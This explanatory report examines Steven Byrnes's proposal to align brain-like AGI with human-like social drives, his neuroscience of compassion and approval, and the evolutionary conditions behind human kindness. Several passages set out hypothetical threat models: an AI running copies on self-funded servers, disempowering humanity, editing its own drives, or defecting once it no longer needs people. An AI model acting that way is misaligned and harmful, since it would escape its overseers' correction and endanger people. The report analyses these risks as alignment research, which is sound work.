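# Would Human Social Instincts Stay Benign in a Superhuman Agent?

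## Why would anyone give an AI human social instincts, and why might they fail?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a hypothetical AI that could learn to do nearly anything a capable person can do. AI alignment researchers study how to make such a system want what its designers meant it to want. One proposal is to give it something like human social instincts, the inborn reactions and drives behind compassion, guilt, pride, spite, the wish to be liked and similar feelings. People often care about each other, keep promises that nobody enforces and feel bad after lying, and these instincts seem to be part of the cause. If engineers could work out how the instincts operate and build something like them into a machine, the machine might come to care about people too. It is much less clear whether it would still care once it had become far more powerful than people.

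Much of the work on this proposal comes from Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who researches AGI safety at the Astera Institute. In the comments under his 2026 post *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes described an AI that runs as 100 copies on 100 servers around the world. It pays for the servers from 100 untraceable bank accounts, each funded by a separate income stream that the AI set up itself. Byrnes thinks an offer of $500 to behave in a certain way would matter to this AI about as much as a small change in any of its other ventures. He was answering a reader who hoped to keep AIs cooperative by paying them, and who replied that a suitably risk-averse AI would value the $500 equally at any level of wealth. If the AI also thinks perhaps a thousand times faster than a person and can rewrite its own code, it is a superhuman agent, meaning one that far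 exceeds people in ability, speed and power over its surroundings. If Byrnes is right that wages and threats have little influence on such an agent, its good behaviour has to come from something it already wants.

### How a brain-like AGI would come to want things

In reinforcement learning, a system tries things, receives a score from a reward function, and becomes more likely to do whatever scored well. Byrnes points out in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 3. Two subsystems* that the same learning algorithm can become very good at chess with one reward function and very good at Go with another. He thinks animals differ in a similar way. In his account, squirrel and human cortexes run roughly similar learning algorithms, but a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts in autumn, while a human's rewards high social status, among many other things.

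An innate drive, such as hunger, is an inborn component of the brain's reward function. When the body is short of food, inborn circuitry produces the feeling of hunger, starts rewarding the cortex for getting food, and reduces fertility, growth and sensitivity to pain.

A desire, by contrast, is a learned preference for something in the world, and it forms because reward followed that thing. Someone who tries a new hobby and enjoys it will want to do it again. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes compares this with hearing that the capital of Uganda is Kampala, which changes a person's beliefs but not their desires. Wanting to get out of debt is also a desire. No circuit in the brainstem contains the concept of debt, so this desire must come from more basic drives combined with a great deal of learning.

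Byrnes places the drives and the learning in different parts of the brain. The Steering Subsystem, as he calls it, is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. It takes up less than a tenth of the brain's volume and holds circuitry that the genome specifies. The Learning Subsystem takes up the rest, and early in life its outputs are close to random. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, a neuroscientist sympathetic to this picture calls it "far from validated in its details" but finds some support for it, including a 2023 study of the mouse brain by Fei Chen and colleagues. They found a disproportionate share of distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. That is roughly what one would expect if evolution stored its species-specific instructions in those regions, though it is also compatible with other theories.

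A brain-like AGI is a hypothetical general AI that learns and chooses by the same kind of algorithm as the human brain. It would keep learning after its makers released it and drop habits that no longer suited it, much as a child does after moving to a distant city. The big difference is that programmers would write the AGI's reward function and could put anything they liked in it. Byrnes thinks the choice of reward function is by far the most important opportunity to influence what the AGI ends up wanting.

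No such AGI exists. Byrnes guesses that a superintelligent one will arrive in 5 to 25 years, though he allows that it could come earlier or later. He also doubts that today's large language models will scale to true general intelligence. Many AI researchers disagree, and Asterisk acknowledges that if they are right, his model of the brain is of little use for AI safety.

Byrnes thinks a brain-like AGI would not pick up social instincts simply by being intelligent. His main evidence is high-functioning sociopaths, who understand language, science and other people, and can carry out elaborate plans. They can also answer quiz questions about honour and justice correctly, but they aren't moved by the answers. Byrnes bases this partly on personal acquaintance, and he grants that sociopaths keep some social instincts, since they are more interested in manipulating people than toys. But he needs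 to show only that a mind can understand ethics without caring about it.

Byrnes also imagines a stranger who insists that people should put pebbles in their ears, and whose only reason is that ears should have pebbles in them. A cleverer listener would be no more persuaded, because the stranger's argument doesn't appeal to anything that already motivates the listener. Byrnes thinks moral reasons motivate people because they ultimately appeal to social instincts. An AGI without those instincts might still act ethically to win allies, but only as long as it needed allies.

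Developers would have to build social instincts into an AI, and Byrnes doubts that they will do so by default. General intelligence does not require these instincts, and nobody yet knows how to code them. It is far easier to reward an AI for, say, raising the balance of a bank account. That would work for a while, until the AI became competent enough to raise the balance by breaking into the bank's website.

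### Specified goals or a trusted process

In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward* (last revised January 2026), Byrnes sorts plans for aligning a brain-like AGI into two broad paths. On the "controlled AGI" path, the designers try to make the AGI pursue a particular goal, such as doing whatever a supervisor asks, or designing a better solar cell without causing a catastrophe. Their confidence comes from knowing what the AGI is trying to do.

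A social-instinct AGI is a brain-like AGI whose reward function includes drives modelled on human social instincts. Its designers may not know in detail what it will end up wanting, so any trust they have in it rests on knowing the process that formed its wants. Similarly, parents choosing a babysitter can write a careful list of instructions, or they can look for a kind person who will cope with whatever the list leaves out.

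To build one, researchers would first work out how the relevant circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem operate. They would then edit the design, since few people want an AGI with human capacities for rage, teenage rebellion or lust for power, and install the edited drives in the reward function. Byrnes most wants to keep two drives, which he calls Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. The first is a reaction to how other people feel, and the second is the same reaction when those feelings are about oneself. He believes the circuit behind compassion for friends is separable from the one behind schadenfreude, so engineers could turn schadenfreude down to zero and compassion up, possibly past anything found in humans. He expects side effects, though, and calls the situation "a bit of a mess". Other social instincts may mix kindness and aggression in ways that nobody can separate.

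The two paths can overlap. A team building a controlled AGI might add social instincts as an extra safeguard against wildly unexpected behaviour, and a team building a social-instinct AGI would want tools for inspecting its goals while debugging it. Byrnes recommends work on both paths because of this overlap and because nobody knows whether either is feasible. However, nature offers no example of a controlled AGI, and in the 2026 *Notes* he says he is much more pessimistic about that path. Others have also looked to human or animal nature for help. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, gave a talk in December 2025 on human-likeness in AI alignment, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has drawn some optimism from maternal instincts.

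### The argument from human possibility

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* gives Byrnes's basic case for the social-instinct path. If humans can act in ways that eventually lead to a good future, sufficiently human-like AGIs probably could too. If humans can't, humanity is in deep trouble whatever anyone builds.

This is a reasonable argument that a good outcome is probably possible, but it leaves open how likely one is. People with ordinary social instincts have founded hospitals and have also run death camps, so a machine with the same instincts could presumably do great good or great harm. Byrnes recognizes this, saying only that humans *sometimes* end up with good motivations and that writing code to produce them reliably is an unsolved problem.

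The premise and the conclusion also concern agents in different positions. The "humans" who might bring about a good future are billions of individuals who argue, vote each other out of office, imprison each other and eventually die. The agent in the conclusion might be subject to none of that. If human decency depends partly on the drives and partly on other people who can push back, an engineer who copied only the drives would copy only part of the cause. The argument doesn't rule this out, because an AGI in so different a position may not count as "sufficiently human-like". The argument depends mostly on that phrase but gives no criteria for meeting it.

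### Two ways to argue that it would be safe

Byrnes discusses this problem in section 12.4.4 of *Two paths forward*, whose heading includes the phrase "no easy guarantees". He distinguishes two possible kinds of argument for trusting a social-instinct AGI.

The easy kind starts from the claim that the AGI is within the human range in every respect. If it is, we don't need to understand how morality works. We can look at how people behave and expect the same of the AGI, just as a doctor can prescribe a drug that has worked in thousands of similar patients without knowing quite why.

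But the claim will be false. An AGI is unlikely to grow up with a human body in a human community, and neuroscientists are unlikely to recover every relevant circuit. Byrnes suggests that a more realistic hope is to understand the 20 percent of the circuitry that produces 80 percent of human social behaviour. The AGI might also have ten times as many virtual neurons as a human brain could hold, and Byrnes says he does not know whether greater intelligence by itself would change its motives. Among brilliant humans, the mathematician Emmy Noether was a good person as far as he can tell, but he thinks the physicist William Shockley was not. Even a firm correlation between intelligence and goodness in humans would be a poor guide to minds well outside the measured range.

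The planned edits further weaken the easy argument. An AGI with no spite and more compassion than any human has ever had may be an improvement, but there is no human population like it from which to predict its behaviour.

That leaves the argument Byrnes calls "hard & fraught". Researchers would have to learn exactly how innate social instincts combine with life experience to produce human moral intuitions. They could then say which features of the instincts and the experience have which effects, and design an AGI accordingly. Byrnes says this would take a whole textbook that nobody has written. Testing the AGI in a sealed environment and inspecting its internal workings would give more evidence, but he doubts that they would be enough on their own.

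Perhaps the AGI need not resemble people "in every respect", but only in the respects that affect how it treats them. To identify those respects, though, one must already understand how instincts and experience produce moral behaviour, so this weaker requirement still depends on the harder argument.

### Five differences from the human case

Machine-learning researchers call it a distribution shift when a change puts an agent in situations unlike those in which its motivations formed. A social-instinct AGI that became superhuman would go through several such shifts at once.

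The most obvious difference between such an AI and a human is power. In the scenario Byrnes plans for, a superintelligence that wanted to disempower humanity could do it. A person who wrongs the neighbours usually has to worry about how they may respond, but this agent might not.

An AGI could also differ from people in **speed**. Silicon chips switch about ten million times faster than neurons do. Byrnes supposes that engineers might be 10,000 times worse than the brain at running its algorithms in parallel, which would still leave an AGI thinking 1,000 times faster than a person. At that speed, it could go through 20 years of experience in about a week, and waiting one minute for a human's answer would be equivalent to waiting nearly 17 hours. Byrnes warns that the true figure could be much lower or higher.

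**Self-modification** is barely an option for people. They can avoid cigarettes to prevent addiction, but they cannot operate on their own brains to remove the capacity for it. Editing code is much easier than brain surgery, so an AGI might be able to stop its desires from changing, or change the drives that produce them.

The agent's **social position** would also be strange, apart from its power. A president has great power but still has friends, rivals and a spouse who are fellow humans, and any of them may come to think less of the president. A superhuman agent might have no equals except copies of itself. This matters if pride and shame depend on the opinions of others whom one takes seriously, because the agent may have no such others.

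The last issue is **upbringing**. Byrnes's rough formula is that suitable social instincts plus suitable life experience yield an AGI with prosocial values. Experience alone is not enough. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees in loving homes, and some of those people lost limbs. But he thinks experience matters even when the instincts are present, since people from very different cultures arrive at systematically different ideas of a good life. In his view, raising an AGI in a human family would probably work if it already had the right instincts, but it would be painfully slow. Thousands of hours of conversation at human pace would take up most of the training time of a system that could otherwise learn 1,000 times faster, and a team that insisted on them could lose to a less careful competitor. Byrnes therefore wonders whether an AGI could learn mostly from sped-up videos of people,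 with labels marking which characters deserve admiration. He does not know whether that would work.

These differences can also compound. Byrnes suggests that, given unlimited time, an agent might outgrow an odd childhood and settle into whatever way of life best suited its innate drives. But a fast agent that can edit itself could take irreversible actions early, or make the desires it formed in its first weeks permanent, before the people who raised it noticed anything wrong.

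## How are compassion and conscience thought to arise from innate drives?

Most people feel bad as soon as they hear that a friend has lost her job. In Byrnes's model of the brain, that feeling comes from inborn circuits in the Steering Subsystem, which contain no information about this friend or about jobs. That information is stored in the cortex as a mass of unlabeled learned patterns, which Byrnes illustrates with entries like "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823 with confidence 0.184". The model therefore has to explain how the right patterns trigger the right inborn reactions. For example, hearing that Xiu finds you cute may thrill you while hearing the same about Fang may not, even though both pieces of news consist of much the same kind of data.

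This is a case of the symbol grounding problem. Byrnes had puzzled over it since 2019 and taught himself neuroscience largely to solve it. He proposed an answer in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024).

### Detecting a person and reading a feeling

The hypothesis starts with crude detectors in the brainstem. Some evidence suggests that humans are born with one for faces, although Byrnes notes in *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety* that it really responds to three dark blobs in a rough triangle. Other detectors would respond to voices, touch or the way people walk. Byrnes thinks they all switch on a single signal, which he calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag. A conspecific is a member of one's own species, so in humans the flag means roughly "I am thinking of a person".

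The flag would be of little use if it worked only when another person was present. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes illustrates the difficulty with a spider. A big spider in plain view is bad, and so is one that has just crawled out of sight. An inborn circuit can detect the visible spider from its shape and movement, but it has no such cues for the hidden one. If the hidden spider produced no punishment signal, a person would stay nervous for a while because the two situations are similar, but would eventually learn that hidden spiders are fine and that closing their eyes solves the problem.

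Byrnes thinks brains avoid this with small learning circuits that he calls short-term predictors. A predictor learns which patterns in the cortex accompany an inborn reaction, such as fright. Its output can then trigger the reaction by itself. Merely believing that a spider is nearby produces a real punishment signal, so the fear doesn't fade.

The same mechanism lets people get a reward just by thinking about each other. Someone who realizes that a confusing remark from an hour ago was a compliment feels pleased now, even with nobody else in the room. Thinking about a friend on another continent can also switch on the flag.

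The brain still has to recognize that the person is in distress. Byrnes suggests that it does this by reusing what people know about distress from their own bodies. When the flag comes on, attention to one's own bodily sensations stops for a fraction of a second. Without that input, the cortex's models of feelings settle on whatever feeling best fits the rest of what is in mind, which at that moment is the other person. A predictor that learned from one's own distress then responds, and because the flag is on, the Steering Subsystem treats the response as information about somebody else.

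Byrnes gives the example of an employee with a tyrannical boss, Zoe. One predictor in the employee's brain works from how things look, and learns that Zoe approaching means a stressful conversation. Another works from the employee's own sensations of stress. Its output is usually trivial, because feeling stressed is a good sign of being stressed. But it also responds when Zoe seems stressed, so the employee's brain can distinguish "this is stressful for me" from "she is stressed".

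Byrnes calls this a transient empathetic simulation, but warns that even this term may be an overstatement. It could be just a learned association between Zoe and stress, with no real attempt to take her point of view. The simulation also covers only feelings. If Zoe is looking at a saxophone, the Steering Subsystem can't use that fact, because it has no concept of a saxophone.

The second predictor has to stop learning while the flag is on. Otherwise, when a friend stubbed a toe, the predictor would signal pain, no pain would arrive, and after enough such errors it would no longer respond to friends' stubbed toes. Beren Millidge (2023), in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, argued that basic empathy needs no such special mechanism and arises by default from the way mammalian brains learn. Byrnes replied in *Against empathy-by-default* that people easily hold different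 opinions about tofu and feta, however similar the two may be, and that a brain that never stopped learning would just as easily separate its own pain from other people's.

### What sets the sign and the size

A person can know that someone is in distress without feeling sorry about it, so Byrnes adds a "friend (+) vs enemy (–)" parameter. When it is positive, the other person's pleasure is rewarding and their displeasure is punishing, which produces compassion. When it is negative, these effects are reversed, which produces spite and schadenfreude. An extremely negative value means that one should attack right now.

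Byrnes thinks this parameter is set mostly by other circuits that he has not worked out, but he suggests one influence on it. If good things tend to happen around someone, for instance because that person brings food when one is hungry, then thinking of them becomes pleasant and the parameter shifts towards "friend". He guesses that the parameter consists of two groups of neurons that inhibit each other, as the groups for hunger and fullness do. He therefore doubts that one can see someone as both a friend and an enemy at the same moment, though one's view of a "frenemy" might switch back and forth very quickly.

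The size of the reward depends on physiological arousal, the bodily alertness that widens the pupils. Byrnes means the brief jump in arousal on noticing a particular person, not general alertness. This jump is larger when more seems to be at stake. For example, he feels about equally warm towards his neighbour and his boss, but he reacts more strongly to how his boss seems to feel. Some causes of the jump are probably inborn, such as a reaction to very tall people, who could win a fight. Others depend on learning who can change one's life.

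Byrnes presents all this in circuit diagrams. It can also be written as a product, which is this report's own illustration and much simpler than any real circuit:

*reward = person flag × friend-or-enemy × arousal × perceived feeling*

The flag is 1 or 0. Friend-or-enemy runs from −1 to +1, arousal from 0 to 1, and perceived feeling from −1 for misery to +1 for delight. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone comes across four visibly suffering beings in turn.

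| Who is suffering | Person flag | Friend or enemy | Arousal | Perceived feeling | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A close friend | 1 | +0.9 | 0.8 | −0.8 | −0.58 |
| A stranger | 1 | +0.1 | 0.3 | −0.8 | −0.02 |
| An enemy | 1 | −0.7 | 0.8 | −0.8 | +0.45 |
| A being not seen as a person | 0 | +0.1 | 0.3 | −0.8 | 0 |

The friend's suffering hurts the onlooker 24 times as much as the stranger's, and the enemy's suffering pleases them. The last row differs from the stranger's only in the flag. The suffering there is just as visible and the onlooker feels no hatred, but the suffering has no effect on them through this circuit.

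The last factor is how the other person *seems* to feel. If the close friend hid her misery behind a smile and her perceived feeling was +0.3, the reward would be about +0.22, so the circuit would make her company pleasant even though she was suffering.

Low arousal towards everybody would shrink all of these rewards together without affecting hunger and thirst, which don't pass through this circuit. This is Byrnes's preferred explanation of sociopathy. The product doesn't capture everything he believes, though. He thinks very high arousal can be unpleasant by itself, which people call being overwhelmed. He also expects that changing from friend to enemy leads to different kinds of behaviour, as well as reversing the sign.

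### How the same circuit makes people want to be liked

Byrnes used to think that the wish to be liked was a separate innate drive. He now thinks the compassion circuit produces it, because of when that circuit is most active. Eye contact is one of its strongest triggers, and when Zoe looks Ahmed in the eye, turns to face him, or walks up and says "hey", she is almost certainly thinking about him. So Ahmed is most sensitive to Zoe's feelings largely when those feelings are about him. Because he comes to desire whatever preceded the rewards, he ends up wanting Zoe to be pleased with *him*, in addition to wanting her to be pleased.

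Byrnes therefore sorts the rewards from this one hypothesized circuit into four groups. Each group is named for the situations that trigger the circuit.

| | The other person is not thinking about oneself | The other person is thinking about oneself |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | **Sympathy Reward**: wanting friends to be happy and not to suffer | **Approval Reward**: wanting friends to like and admire one, and to give credit instead of blame |
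| **Enemy** | **Schadenfreude Reward**: wanting enemies to suffer | **Provocation Reward**: wanting to pick fights with enemies |

In Byrnes's experience, compassion and the wish to be liked vary somewhat independently from person to person, though he attributes both to one circuit. He explains this by differences in what tends to set the circuit off. He imagines a woman called Phoebe who barely reacts to people at the edge of her vision or to voices across the room, but reacts reliably when someone meets her eye. Her circuit fires mostly when others are thinking about her, so she would grow up caring more about being liked than about how people are doing. He suspects that many autistic people show the opposite pattern, because they readily notice people in the background but find eye contact overwhelming and avoid it.

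People also want approval from some individuals far more than from others. Byrnes once thought that people value someone's approval in proportion to how much they admire that person. He now thinks they value it in proportion to how high-stakes the interaction feels, provided they don't see the person as an enemy. For example, his nine-year-old constantly tried to impress his parents but cared very little about a four-year-old who idolised him. The old theory explains this about as well, since the boy presumably admired his parents more too. If the new theory is right, a superhuman agent might admire people but care little about their approval, because its interactions with them wouldn't feel high-stakes.

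### Pride when nobody is watching

Because of the predictors, a person can get Approval Reward just by imagining an audience. The imagined audience gives a much weaker reward than a real one, but the reward is immediate and always available. Byrnes thinks nearly everyone is addicted to it, and wouldn't be surprised if a typical person got a small amount 10,000 times a day.

People usually imagine others' approval without noticing it. Whenever someone important to him praised one of his blog posts, Byrnes felt a strong urge to reread it, though rereading it was a waste of time. He eventually concluded that he was imagining the other person reading each paragraph and liking it. In his account, pride is often this kind of imagined approval. A teenager whose friends like baggy jeans feels a little pride when he puts on a pair, and a little more when he mocks a stranger in skinny ones.

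Imagined disapproval works the same way, except that it feels bad instead of good. Someone tempted to lie may picture a friend finding out, and the unpleasantness of that thought makes lying seem like a bad idea. On this hypothesis, conscience is roughly this reaction, though whether it would survive in an agent that had no chance of being caught is a separate question.

Byrnes traces self-image to the same source. When people think about themselves doing something, rather than just doing it, they see themselves partly from outside, which brings in how they look to others. Thoughts about oneself therefore tend to feel good when they show something one's friends would admire. For example, a woman might enjoy both reading in bed and walking alone. If her friends love the outdoors and find reading embarrassing, she will probably think of walking as what she really wants and reading as a bad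 habit. If her friends are bookish, she will probably think the reverse. Byrnes thinks this division also predicts where she will apply willpower and which desires she would remove if she could.

Nothing in the circuit favours honesty or kindness as such. Byrnes says the norms people pick up this way can make them honest or ruthless, clean or dishevelled, depending on whom they admire. Thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds. If conscience works like this, copying the drive into a machine would make it ready to acquire *some* conscience, but the content of that conscience would have to come from elsewhere.

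*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes two ways a person can come to take pride in something, using the example of Bob, a proud wine connoisseur. On the "person-first" route, Bob's friends or favourite celebrities admire people who know about wine, so he learns about it and feels proud. On the "desire-first" route, Bob starts out loving wine, then comes to admire other people who love it and is proud to be like them. Byrnes explains his own scrupulous honesty by the desire-first route. He has always hated being confused and enjoyed understanding things, and he thinks this grew into pride in being clear and truthful with others. He suspects that some more direct "cross-talk" between a person's own tastes and their thoughts about other people is also involved, but says he is still hazy on the details.

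Moral indignation is harder to explain. One reader objected to Byrnes that punishing liars wins approval only if onlookers already take punishment as a sign that one values honesty, so Approval Reward could sustain the practice but couldn't have started it. Byrnes proposed two stages in reply. First, people get angry at those who are in their way, as when Alice wants pizza and her sister Beth argues for sushi, and everyone notices that anger at a person usually goes with disliking what that person does. Carol can then impress Doris, who prizes honesty, by getting angry at a liar. The reader found this plausible, but it depends on Alice's brain coming to treat Beth more like an enemy, through a mechanism that Byrnes says he hasn't worked through in detail.

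### How much of this is known

Byrnes is less confident in the later parts of his hypothesis. He considers the inborn detectors and the short-term predictors "rock-solid", and he feels "pretty good" about the idea that the brain briefly reads other people's feelings with its own machinery. The compassion circuit is newer and more speculative, and he calls it oversimplified at best.

The best-supported parts of Byrnes's account are the least specific to compassion. Nearly all animals behave differently towards their own species than towards everything else, so their brains must detect their own species somehow. Neuroscientists have identified cells in the hypothalamus that drive hunger, and a brainstem region of about 30,000 neurons, the locus coeruleus, which Byrnes takes to be the brain's main controller of arousal. These findings make a circuit like his look possible, but nobody has found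 it. He guesses that the person flag is in the medial preoptic hypothalamus, but he isn't sure. As far as he knows, nobody has identified the friend and enemy cells, which are probably among the hundreds of small cell groups in the hypothalamus that nobody has studied.

Experiments on rats give some indirect support. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes cites Márquez and colleagues (2015), whose rats helped other rats by choosing one arm of a T-shaped maze, and Bartal and colleagues (2014), whose rats freed trapped companions, but only those they felt friendly towards. A friend-or-enemy parameter would predict the second result. But Byrnes admits that neither result requires his circuit, because rats might squeak in a particular way when they are happy, and other rats might find the squeak rewarding. He also found no evidence either way on whether rats go out of their way to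 make rats they hate suffer, so even if rodents have the circuit, it might produce only compassion.

Human experience doesn't settle the matter either. One suggestion is that anger can grow when we briefly empathise with someone and sense that they are happy and calm. A reader commenting on Millidge's essay replied that it felt more like reacting directly to the other person's behaviour, with no impression of their inner state in between. If that is right, some of the cases that Byrnes's circuit seems to explain may not involve reading feelings at all.

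A bigger weakness is that the theory can explain almost any social behaviour after the fact. If someone helps a colleague, the parameter was positive, and if he gloats, it was negative. Until somebody works out what sets the parameter, nobody can use the theory to predict who will count as a friend. The theory does make some testable predictions, one of which is that people with naturally low arousal, such as extraverts and thrill-seekers, should tend to care more about status relative to compassion. Byrnes says he hasn't checked this and doesn't regard it as a strong prediction. A more direct test would be to find an inborn face detector, trace the cells it connects to, and study them one by one as candidates for the person flag.

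### Could most of it be learned instead?

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience while running a startup, thinks that far less of human social life is innate. In his view, the brain is mainly a general learning machine with a few simple drives. The most important are curiosity and what he calls empowerment, roughly the drive to have many options in the future. A baby learns to control its arms because this gives it more options. It then discovers that its parents' beliefs and moods greatly affect its life, and it tries to influence those too. Cannell thinks the desire for status develops from this very early, without an innate drive for status.

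Byrnes agrees that people learn many useful things this way, such as the value of money, but he doubts that a baby could work out what will empower it. He argues that newborn bats flap their arms constantly and newborn humans don't, although flapping is equally useless to both at that age. Cannell replies that human babies do run equivalent experiments with their limbs, and that most of the difference comes from the shape of the arm.

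Byrnes's second argument is that some people care about status much more than others, and he is fairly sure that this difference depends on their genes and has little to do with their intelligence. That would be strange if people sought status only because it was useful. Cannell answers that genes could adjust general settings, such as the weight a child's brain gives to curiosity, and so affect how much the child later cares about status. This seems a fair reply, so heritability alone can't decide the question.

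Byrnes has stronger evidence in cases where a social feeling brings no advantage. People envy fictional characters and get angry at inanimate objects, neither of which they can influence. Byrnes also points out that people usually don't take revenge in order to gain a useful reputation, even though being quick to take revenge may earn them one. Cannell could still reply that a generally useful habit has spread to cases where it is useless, and Byrnes concedes that the evidence can be disputed.

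Cannell and Byrnes agree that altruism rests on innate social instincts and that designers would have to put them into an AGI. But Byrnes guesses that he would list about 30 separate inborn social reactions and Cannell only about 5. Byrnes has since narrowed the gap by deriving the wish to be liked from the compassion circuit, which takes one drive off his list.

The remaining dispute is mainly about Approval Reward, which may be the most important part for a superhuman agent. If Cannell is right, people learn to want others' approval because others can help or hinder them, so an agent that no longer needed people would have lost its original reason to care what they thought. On Byrnes's account, approval is rewarding in itself, so an agent could keep wanting it after it stopped needing people, as long as human reactions still caused it some arousal.

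## What conditions did human social instincts evolve to fit?

Natural selection tends to remove traits that help others but harm their owner, so biologists have had to explain why people are kind at all. Their main explanations each require that people be related, likely to meet again, free to choose other partners, or able to gang up on a bully. A superhuman agent among people would meet few of these conditions, perhaps none. How much this matters depends on whether kindness needs these conditions to continue or only needed them to evolve.

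### Why kindness paid

**Kin selection** explains kindness to relatives. W. D. Hamilton showed that natural selection favours helping a relative when *r > c/b*, where *c* is the loss to the helper and *b* the benefit to the recipient. *Non-vertical cultural transmission, assortment and the evolution of cooperation* defines relatedness, *r*, as the probability that the two share a given gene by descent. For full siblings *r* is one half, so helping is favoured if the benefit is more than twice the loss. *Evolution of Cooperation* gives the example of a sterile worker ant, which spreads its genes by helping the queen. An AI shares no genes with people. Its closest relatives would be copies of itself, so kin selection would favour kindness among the copies.

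Robert Trivers explained help between non-relatives by **reciprocity**. A favour can benefit the helper if the recipient later returns it, but only if the two are likely enough to meet again. *Altruistic behaviors and cooperation among gifted adolescents* also reviews indirect reciprocity, in which someone else returns the favour because the helper has a good reputation. This requires third parties who see or hear about what people do.

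**Partner choice** rewards generosity because people choose whom to hunt with, trade with and marry, and a stingy person loses out to more generous rivals. This gives someone a reason to be generous only if they need partners and those partners can go elsewhere. Zeng, Cheng and Henrich, in *Dominance in Humans*, describe how subordinates have leverage over a dominant individual when they provide something that individual can't take by force, such as help in a war. Customs such as marrying outside the band and exchanging gifts with other bands increased this leverage by giving people somewhere else to go. A superhuman agent might need nothing that people could withhold, and people might be unable to move beyond its reach.

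The anthropologist Christopher Boehm's account of **reverse dominance** is the most relevant to a powerful agent. Chimpanzees, gorillas and human kingdoms have dominant leaders, but in many small societies grown men live more or less as political equals. Boehm, Barclay and colleagues (1993), in *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, attribute this to followers who join forces to dominate their leaders. They may ridicule, ignore or leave a bossy man, or kill him as a last resort. A !Kung community in southern Africa might execute "extremely aggressive men", and the Yaruro of South America killed a chief who had made his own deals with outsiders. Boehm notes that a whole community can readily kill a man who has no bodyguards or loyal police force.

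Boehm later argued that these killings shaped human nature. The primatologist Richard Wrangham sets out the argument in *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness* (2021). An alliance that could kill the strongest man in the group could kill anyone, so it became dangerous to be known as selfish or troublesome. Over at least 12,000 generations, selection would have favoured people who were inclined to follow norms. Wrangham compares this good behaviour to a self-imposed tax that keeps people safe from the punishing alliance.

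He also notes that other animals show compassion and concern, while guilt, shame and a sense of duty seem to be uniquely human. If so, compassion is probably older than the coalitions, and conscience may be largely a product of them. In Byrnes's terms, Sympathy Reward could have evolved without any threat from a coalition, but that threat might explain why Approval Reward is so strong in humans. This is compatible with Byrnes's view that one circuit produces both, because selection could have changed what triggers the circuit.

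Wrangham admits that the execution hypothesis has problems. Nobody has formally modelled when subordinates gain by killing a leader, who may also be useful to them. Nobody knows how often people executed each other in the Pleistocene, the epoch that ended about 11,700 years ago. Chimpanzees also sometimes kill members of their own group, yet they haven't evolved a human sense of fairness. Wrangham answers that only humans have enough language to plan a killing that is safe for the killers. If he is right, the restraint depended on people's ability to conspire against the strongest individual without being caught. That would be difficult against an agent that could read their messages and outthink them.

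### How equal were our ancestors?

Boehm's theory assumes that humans spent most of their recent evolution in small, fairly equal bands. In *Human social organization during the Late Pleistocene*, Singh and Glowacki (2022) say they think this picture relies too heavily on a few recent peoples. They list foragers in 34 regions who were at least partly settled, many of whom also lived in large groups or had marked inequality. The Calusa of Florida grew very little and got most of their food from the water, yet they had 50 to 60 villages and a hereditary ruler who collected tribute. Boehm excluded such societies from his database of 150 foraging peoples. Even the !Kung may once have been less equal. Early reports describe hereditary leaders, and !Kung institutions weakened after farmers and herders moved into their territory in the 1920s.

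Unequal societies could have affected human evolution even if they were rare, because they could be densely populated. Singh and Glowacki imagine 500 equal patches of land. In 499 of them, people live at !Kung densities of 10 to 16 per 100 square kilometres. In the remaining patch, foragers live at the highest density known from New Guinea, 2,500 per 100 square kilometres. About a quarter of all the people would live in that one patch.

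Direct evidence from the period itself is much scarcer. Most of the lavish burials that suggest inherited wealth are in Europe or around the Mediterranean and are less than 35,000 years old. Singh and Glowacki also list 27 African sites between about 130,000 and 40,000 years old, but these mainly show that people ate dense, reliable foods such as shellfish. Singh and Glowacki infer the inequality from how recent foragers live in similar places. Rising seas have probably covered or damaged many of the sites that could test this inference.

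Boehm's mechanism has better support than his assumption about how common it was. *Fiercely Egalitarian* (Thomson, Lew-Levy and colleagues, 2025) analysed 666 observations of four African forager groups. In three of them, people formed coalitions to suppress anyone who tried to rise above the rest. People in the fourth, who invest more labour in future returns, used fewer such methods. But the researchers chose African groups because these are among the most equal known. In their earlier worldwide search, the first 400 paragraphs they coded described hierarchy more often than equality among foragers, though their search terms may have favoured that result.

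People can live in an equal society without loving equality. In *The 'I' in Egalitarianism*, Smith, Stibbard-Hawkes and colleagues (2025) asked 117 Hadza, members of a Tanzanian people known for sharing food, to redistribute food in private between themselves and another camp member. When participants started with more than the other person, 40.9 percent gave some away, but 30 percent took even more. The most common choice across the tasks was to take everything. The researchers suggest that Hadza may share widely because others demand it or enforce a norm of fairness. This is discouraging if we hope to find a strong innate preference for equality to copy. Still, demands from others can't easily explain all of the generosity, since participants made these choices in private.

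On both accounts, people also have an inborn desire to dominate. Boehm argues that this is why equality takes constant work. Singh and Glowacki add that if some ancestral societies let people accumulate resources and use them to coerce others, selection would have favoured seeking dominance flexibly, when it was advantageous. So an engineer who copied human social instincts unedited might get both compassion and a readiness to dominate when nobody can object.

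### When cooperation pays the strong

The prisoner's dilemma shows why a self-interested player might stop cooperating as it becomes more powerful. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets *R* if both cooperate and *P* if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets *T* and the other gets *S*, where *T > R > P > S*. In a single round, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

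If the players meet repeatedly, the weaker one can threaten to answer any defection by defecting forever. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value of a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. It lies between 0 and 1, and it can represent either patience or the probability that there will be a next round. A strong player who always cooperates gets

*R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ)*

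A strong player who defects gets *T* once and *P* in every later round, for a total of

*T + δP / (1 − δ)*

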